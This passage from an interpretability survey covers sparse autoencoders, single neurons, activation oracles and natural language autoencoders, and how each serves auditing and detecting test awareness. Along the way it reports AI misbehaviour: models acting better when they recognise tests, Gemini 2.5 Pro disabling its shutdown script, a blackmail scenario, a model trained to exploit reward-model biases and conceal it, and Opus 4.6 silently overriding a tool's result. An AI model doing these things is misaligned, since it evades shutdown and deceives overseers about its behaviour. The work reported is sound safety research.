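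Holding the attention weights fixed is a more serious limitation. The graph can show that information about spiders moved from the word "webs" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "webs". In the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, the answer depended almost entirely on whether the closing bracket attended to its partner, and a graph of this kind would include that link without explaining it. The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question when the model mainly has to find the right option and copy its letter.

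Attention is hard to add because its weights depend on two positions. One position supplies a *query* and the other a *key*, and the score is their dot product. The effect of a feature in the query therefore depends on which features are in the key. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs to consider for one attention head and one pair of positions. The softmax then makes each position's weight also depend on the scores of all the others.

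Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That rate is low for a method meant to explain the whole network, but respectable for a tool for generating hypotheses.

### What reconstructions lose

A dictionary that missed nothing could replace the real activations without affecting the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting just one of the SAE dictionaries of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

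This sounds much worse than the figures in most SAE papers, and Bushnaq thinks the difference comes from the units. Papers report the rise in *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, on a linear scale. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 sets a model back much further than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute. He extrapolated his conversion from published scaling curves. Neel Nanda replied that the point seemed true but that the right curve for a given model is difficult to find. Newer SAEs also reconstruct better, so the estimate describes SAEs as of 2024.

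The missing part isn't like random noise either. A small error along a direction that later layers read can change the answer, while a large error along a direction that nothing reads changes nothing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found evidence of this gap in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, in which they kept roughly the 50 most active neurons in a layer, dropped the rest, and corrected the output with one trained matrix. The neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Some of what the transcoders reconstruct must therefore matter little to the model's behaviour. (The correction matrix was trained partly to keep the predictions close, which gives the neurons an edge over a transcoder trained only on reconstruction.)

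A full inventory of features should also be reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points and looked for features with a close match in the other run. About 9,800 of 32,000 features had one, but when they trained transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 did, or roughly 2 percent. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, since there can be several good ways to decompose the same layer, but then the features found depend partly on the training run.

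Dictionaries of directions could also be the wrong format for some concepts. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model of a car driving in a hilly landscape. Moving an activation in a straight line from one car position to another produces garbled output along the way, so the positions must lie on some curved shape. The circles in the modular-addition networks are a simple example of such a shape. An SAE could cover a circle with many features, each for a short stretch, but the feature labels would not show that the stretches form a circle.

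### Features that miss their own examples

An SAE can fail even when its reconstruction is perfect. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "spider" has the direction (0, 1). Every spider is an animal, so the activation for a spider is (1, 1). A sensible dictionary contains these two directions and activates both features at strength 1 for a spider, giving a total sparsity penalty of 2λ.

If the "spider" direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), which means "spider and therefore animal", the SAE can rebuild (1, 1) from this feature alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training pushes the SAE toward this solution. The "animal" feature then no longer fires on spiders, but it still fires on cats and dogs, and anyone who looked at its top examples would label it "animal".

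Researchers call this *feature absorption*. It happens because the training objective rewards using fewer features over using the right ones, and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal it. Someone who relied on the "animal" feature to check whether a model is representing an animal would get a wrong answer for spiders. More seriously, someone who relied on a "deception" feature could miss the most specific kinds of deception.

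### Comparisons with plain probes

If an SAE finds the model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of its features should detect those concepts well. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, under conditions where a plain probe should struggle, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. On average, classifiers built from SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations in every condition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that better reconstruction may not be a good guide to performance on tasks people care about.

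Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety problem. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that were absent from the training data. Plain probes, which can use the entire activation, were almost perfect. Detectors made from a few meaningful SAE features did worse, although the team had hoped they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In an earlier update, the team's two main goals had been scaling SAEs and basic science on SAEs. It now announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

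In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts mentions that SAEs also lost to simple baselines on another benchmark, AxBench, but he is less gloomy about what such results mean for the field. He notes that post-training researchers have had setbacks too and kept working without declaring a crisis.

Defenders of SAEs usually argue that these comparisons test the wrong thing, because a dictionary, unlike a probe, can find concepts that nobody expected. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAEs finding curve detectors that researchers had not seen among an image model's neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues list studies in which SAE features helped to remove a bias from a classifier, or to find unwanted preferences in a model that scores text.

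The defence is reasonable, but Kantamneni and colleagues also weakened it. They used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, which is much closer to discovery than ordinary classification. The SAEs seemed promising until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. They also note that the earlier successes are each a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes some of the problem to the written labels, which should improve as the AI systems that write them improve. Better labels would help people search a dictionary, but they wouldn't make an absorbed feature fire. A later section covers audits of models with hidden behaviours, which test discovery more directly.

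### Back to single neurons

Researchers trained all these dictionaries because they thought neurons were too muddled to study. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake.

The best-known muddled neuron is in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, and it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had looked at its images hundreds of times before he asked what they might all have in common. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These extra cases matter because a determined person can find something in common between any two pictures, so a description is somewhat more credible if it also predicts the neuron's response to new ones.

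Cammarata mainly blames InceptionV1's architecture for the rest of its uninterpretable neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. When he retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of them were. In language models, he attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated concepts.

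Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counts each sign as a separate *pole*. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative would therefore count as two poles with one main job each. He says the 90 percent figure also depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing". For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

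People have compared the 90 percent with a figure of 1.7 percent from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two are not directly comparable. In that project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that only 5,203 of these captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. This measures how well the explanations predict activity, not whether a neuron has "one main job". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same model, though still a different standard. It reports that Cammarata now judges about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning.

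### Evidence beyond the essay

The case for neurons also rests on work that came before Cammarata's audit. In November 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful to the model. Its researchers applied attribution methods designed for transcoders directly to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski recount that in some settings this gave circuits as good as those built from learned features.

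Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons that the transcoders replace. Many features turned out to be near-copies of a single neuron, reading and writing almost the same directions. In late layers these copies accounted for about half of all feature activations or more, although they were a small part of most dictionaries. They were also the features most likely to come back in a second training run. In the dictionary with a million features, about 91 percent of them recurred, compared with about 1 percent of the others. (Shabalin and Piotrowski say that "only" the copies recur, which is too strong, since the others are so numerous that they make up about half of all recurring features.)

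Researchers may still need a dictionary to study very specific concepts or the early part of the computation. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron. The features fired on the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, and the neurons almost never did. The near-copies were also rare in early layers.

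Goodfire published a technical companion to Cammarata's essay in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many small expert networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, and could simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing it.

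The 73 percent is more impressive, because even a vague description makes it easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay does. They write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, not always just one.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that some of the confusion about neurons came from looking at what activates them instead of at their output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron outputs "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons output two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. However,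 Shone and Dunlap report in *Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with SAE features.

### How far clean neurons get us

Nanda calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings.

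Even if every neuron responded to a single concept, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension. If even a small fraction of them write different concepts, many of their directions have to overlap. Single-concept neurons would make it easier to study what the MLPs compute, but an activation read from the residual stream would still be a mixture of concepts.

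The number of neurons involved is another problem. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the 2.9 percent limit of Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the one expert network that processes every token in the model Goodfire tested. Counting that network raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8 to about 18 percent, although a better way of choosing them lowers it to 12. Nobody can read a list of 286,000 neurons to learn why a model wrote one word. An explanation of a particular behaviour may need far fewer, since most of those neurons presumably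 support other aspects of the prediction.

It is also unclear how well descriptions hold up outside ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field originally aimed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on typical web pages could fail on the unusual inputs that matter for that aim.

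Nanda's deeper worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is about combinations of neurons. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. The neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and labels for single neurons don't describe what any of those pairs do together.

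One response is to use data to identify which neurons work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traced influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B across ten million prompts and grouped those that were repeatedly influential at the same time. One group consists of six neurons in six different layers, which make words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing them drastically changed the model's predictions after "an", with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, where 0 means they are identical). Keeping only these six and four neurons that are always active, and switching off every other neuron in the same six layers, left the predictions nearly unchanged, with a median of 0.053. The attention heads and the other 26 layers kept working throughout, so the ten neurons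 are enough only when nearly all of the network is still running.

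## The case for useful partial readings: written descriptions of activations

Nobody has decomposed a whole language model into parts that people understand, and some researchers no longer think this is necessary. On their *pragmatic* view, a reading can leave most of an activation unexplained as long as people can check the reading and it helps them make better decisions about the model.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out this view in late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 percent of the time on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and took the most ethical action when it detected one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction that represents being tested and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, which raised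 the rate of misbehaviour to about 8 percent. The team didn't need to know how the model recognises tests to learn that the original result was misleading.

The post advises researchers to choose a *proxy task*, an objective test whose result would change their minds about whether they are making progress toward their real goal. The DeepMind team says it learned this from its work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it judged its progress by the SAEs' reconstruction error, but it was unclear what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. On the Sonnet 4.5 problem, SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction.

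The post also recommends trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems in a terminal and sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. Methods that read activations need to be judged against simple approaches like this one.

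A critic commented on the post that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for, and that reasoning about impact steers people away from important discoveries. The DeepMind team concedes that this may be true and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but it expects more than enough to do so without encouragement.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen and others introduced the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, the number of the layer the activations come from, and one placeholder token for each activation. Researchers add each activation to the oracle's own residual stream at its placeholder, in an early layer. The oracle then writes an answer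 in the usual way.

A copy of the model can't do this reliably without training. Karvonen and his collaborators used about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions.** The model under study has an instruction such as "act like a pirate", and the oracle answers questions about how it tends to behave.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for example, whether a text is positive.
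- **Nearby text.** The oracle gets an activation and predicts the words that came before or after it. Nobody has to label anything, so this kind is easy to produce in bulk.

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then applied the oracles to models altered to conceal information. One of these models outputs hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The researchers gave the oracle activations from the token that opens the model's reply, along with the question "What is the secret word?" Anthropic reports that the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, although their training included no activations from the altered models. On the fourth task, ordinary prompting could get the model to output the concealed information.

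The same post raises the worry that an oracle could report its own inference as the other model's belief. For example, a model's activations might contain several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it could draw the conclusion itself. Probes mostly avoid this problem because they are so simple.

### Reading the activation or the nearby text

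Arya Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracles on more realistic problems in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). On one set of questions, 49.4 percent of the answers were vague or generic. An answer like "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits nearly any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

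Even a correct answer may contain only what a reader could get from the transcript. The oracle learns to recover nearby words in about 600,000 of its million training examples. If the text just before an activation mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only be paraphrasing that text, which researchers call *text inversion*.

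To separate the two possibilities, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model logic and geometry puzzles in a complete version and in a version that lacked a necessary fact. They chose 54 neutral phrases from its solutions, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

| Puzzle | Words at the position read | Oracle answered "missing information" |
|---|---|---|
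| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete puzzle's solution | 57% |

The top and bottom rows have identical words at the position read, but the model had seen different puzzles. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases, so it was probably responding to the words. (It's also possible that the activations over those few words didn't encode the missing fact. A probe that could tell the two rows apart would have ruled this out.)

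An oracle can even answer questions without reading any activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked one about topics that some Chinese models lie about. It did as well or better without activations, since it was built from one of those models, which already contained the facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends this no-activation control as a standard check. If an oracle does as well without activations, its answers don't show what the activations add.

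Some results were positive. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before any change showed in the text. The oracle also picked the correct reason for a model's change of course from four options 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the same few words. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

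*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes how the oracles are trained. The new oracles learn from text that the model under study wrote, read activations from several layers and positions at once, and receive those activations at greater strength. The developers also replaced many of the training questions. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write questions about the second half that can't be answered from the first half's text but might be answered from its activations. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, but the answers became much less vague.

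The developers also found that some of the earlier failures came from the scoring. Jakkli and colleagues had asked whether a model's answer was influenced by the user's stated preference, and the oracle's AUC was at best 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. On a similar task, the developers found that the original oracle nearly always said "No", which gave an accuracy of 50 percent. Scoring it by how strongly it favoured "Yes" in each case gave an AUC of 0.83. The wording of a question also matters, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* asks its oracle about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders and averages the results.

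### Natural language autoencoders

Someone using an oracle has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models made from the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those passages and predicts the original activation.

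If $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. The researchers report the result as the variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) for a text about Korean history and (0, 1) for a recipe. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and returning it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor instead returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error for each is 0.18, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

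The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because it outputs words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

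#### Why the text need not be true

This objective does not reward true statements. In the example above, the verbaliser could write "hens" for the Korean text and "ice cubes" for the recipe. If the reconstructor learned to turn "hens" into (1, 0) and "ice cubes" into (0, 1), the variance explained would be 1 even though both descriptions would be false. This is the main objection Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly.

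The initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so little hidden information depends on the exact wording. These tests don't address whether the statements are true, because "hens" would still work as a code for Korea after translation.

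Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested that with the reconstructor of a released NLA. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own description rather than to one from another conversation. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in each of 35 descriptions to make it false. The reconstructor ranked the original above the altered version 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing. The study assumes that the original descriptions were true. If some of the replaced claims were already false, neither version was correct in those cases, and the reconstructor's success rate on true claims could be higher.

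### Editing the description

Changing the descriptions can change what the model does, which is one reason to take them seriously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time. In one case, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

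The new description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might make "mouse" more likely in any context. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description increased the share of odd numbers more than adding a random direction did.

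Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction might act like a new instruction in the prompt. They add that the result would be the same if the activation represented the task or held a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

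The descriptions can be useful even if such questions stay open. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the user mentioned vodka, which could have been a clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Anyone could check these examples directly, without knowing what the model represented at each token.

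### Measuring awareness of tests

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. They instead chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another language model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness.

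By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never wrote that it suspected a test. By comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports test-awareness rates of 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 percent in ordinary use of Claude.ai.

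A transcript counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so small errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware. Two positives in 50 are also too few to set a precise baseline, so the evaluations just above 5 percent are weak evidence. The gap between 26 percent and under 1 percent is much harder to explain as noise.

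There is no ground truth for what a model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. They also rewrote prompts to sound more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations with rewritten prompts. Šekrst and Geld point out that a model that only represented "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way. These checks are evidence of some internal difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that the difference amounts to the thought "I am being tested".

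The measure can also underestimate a model's awareness of being tested. In a simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript where the model wrote nothing about a test, a description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But across the whole evaluation, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model stated it. The 50 tokens could easily miss a short statement in a response of several thousand. A more serious problem is that even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

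### An audit without the training data

The best evidence for usefulness comes from an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models* (the models that score answers during training). It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting these biases, not just list its odd habits.

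The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, and agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time. In a typical win, the agent got the model to write a recipe with chocolate, then found descriptions that called this a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help with or without the training data. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects the habits. (Both tools were trained on general text. In earlier work, SAEs did help when their training data included the invented study.)

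Most audits with an NLA still failed, and having the NLA didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search the documents that contained the invented study, they found the study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the altered model itself, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford documents. As with the oracle whose weights already held the censored facts, part of the NLA's answer might have come from its weights rather than from the activation. This weakens the claim that the activation encoded the motive, but it hardly matters to an auditor, since the information comes from the suspect model either way.

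Whether the audit worked depended on the layer the NLA was trained on. Descriptions from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases but not what linked them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar effect in Qwen3-8B. For six models with secret words, an NLA trained on layer 24 identified the word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on these models.

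Auditors may not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied four models and found that an NLA could be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of each. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

### Deciding which statements to trust

Such an invented detail is called a *confabulation*. In the rabbit example, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Most confabulations are closer to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA gave the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that the rate of false statements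 stayed roughly constant during training.

They recommend trusting a statement more if it recurs at several positions, and found that recurring statements about the text were more likely to be true. Repetition helps filter out random inventions but is less useful against systematic ones, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbaliser reads them all. A related check for oracles is to ask the same question ten times and see how many answers agree. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6 percent overall but 94.3 percent in the cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed, about a fifth of the total.

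Other methods can test a more specific explanation. In one transcript, a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account of where 491 came from. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. The descriptions also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer, but the graph neither confirms nor rules out deception.

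Jakkli and colleagues propose training oracles to admit uncertainty. The closest experiment so far is by Bazzani and Mossing, who used a language model as a judge to reward an NLA for true claims and penalise it for false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. For example, a description of a Korean cultural event became "Academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with a small increase in vagueness. However, the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. Greater accuracy on checkable claims is only indirect evidence that the uncheckable ones improved too.

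More training on reconstruction doesn't solve the problem either. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Their tests do give some evidence against pure text inversion. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, or a book's period, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions must have made available something the model couldn't state when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a strong model may not need the descriptions for these tasks.

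These descriptions seem least useful for working out why a model did something. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a change to a prompt, such as renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", would alter a model's behaviour. They counted a predicted effect as real if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 or less. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

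Someone who can rerun the model can make the change and see what happens. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates models that cheated or deceived, found this by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis about a model's motives. But it requires a hypothesis first, and in the case of the Russian answers, the hypothesis came from reading the descriptions.

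## Does the model use the content that can be read?

Probes, lenses and written descriptions all recover information that an activation encodes, but the model may not use that information. In the first section's two-number network, for example, a probe reads one number perfectly even though the output ignores it. People who rely on these methods tend to treat a clear reading as evidence of what the model uses, while those who insist on interventions treat it as a guess that still needs testing. The example shows that the second group is right in principle. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained models behave this way, and researchers were running them on much older language models.

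### What a probe learns by itself

A probe's accuracy depends on both the activations and what the probe learns in its own training. For example, *part-of-speech tagging* means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Many words nearly always take the same label, so a flexible probe with enough examples could memorise a label for each word. It could then score well even if the activations recorded only the identity of each word and the network did not represent parts of speech.

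Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this called the *control task*. They randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. For example, "run" might get the tag for a comma and keep it in both "they run" and "a long run". The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

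A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained on activations from the 2018 language model ELMo, got 97.3 percent of the real tags right and 92.8 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26 points. The larger probe's lead of 0.1 points on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second, perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read in the first.

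Accuracy on a control task is meant to measure the probe alone, but it also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags can produce a fairly trivial task that doesn't look like natural language.

A selective probe can still be detecting a correlate of the property rather than the property itself. If nouns tended to come late in sentences, a probe could partly predict them from position, and a comparison with random tags wouldn't reveal this. No comparison between probes can show whether the network uses the information.

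### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They trained a linear probe to predict a property and removed the directions it relied on from every activation. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with

$$h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

so that a measurement along $w$ always gives zero. They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions as well, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they let the model predict words from the altered activations.

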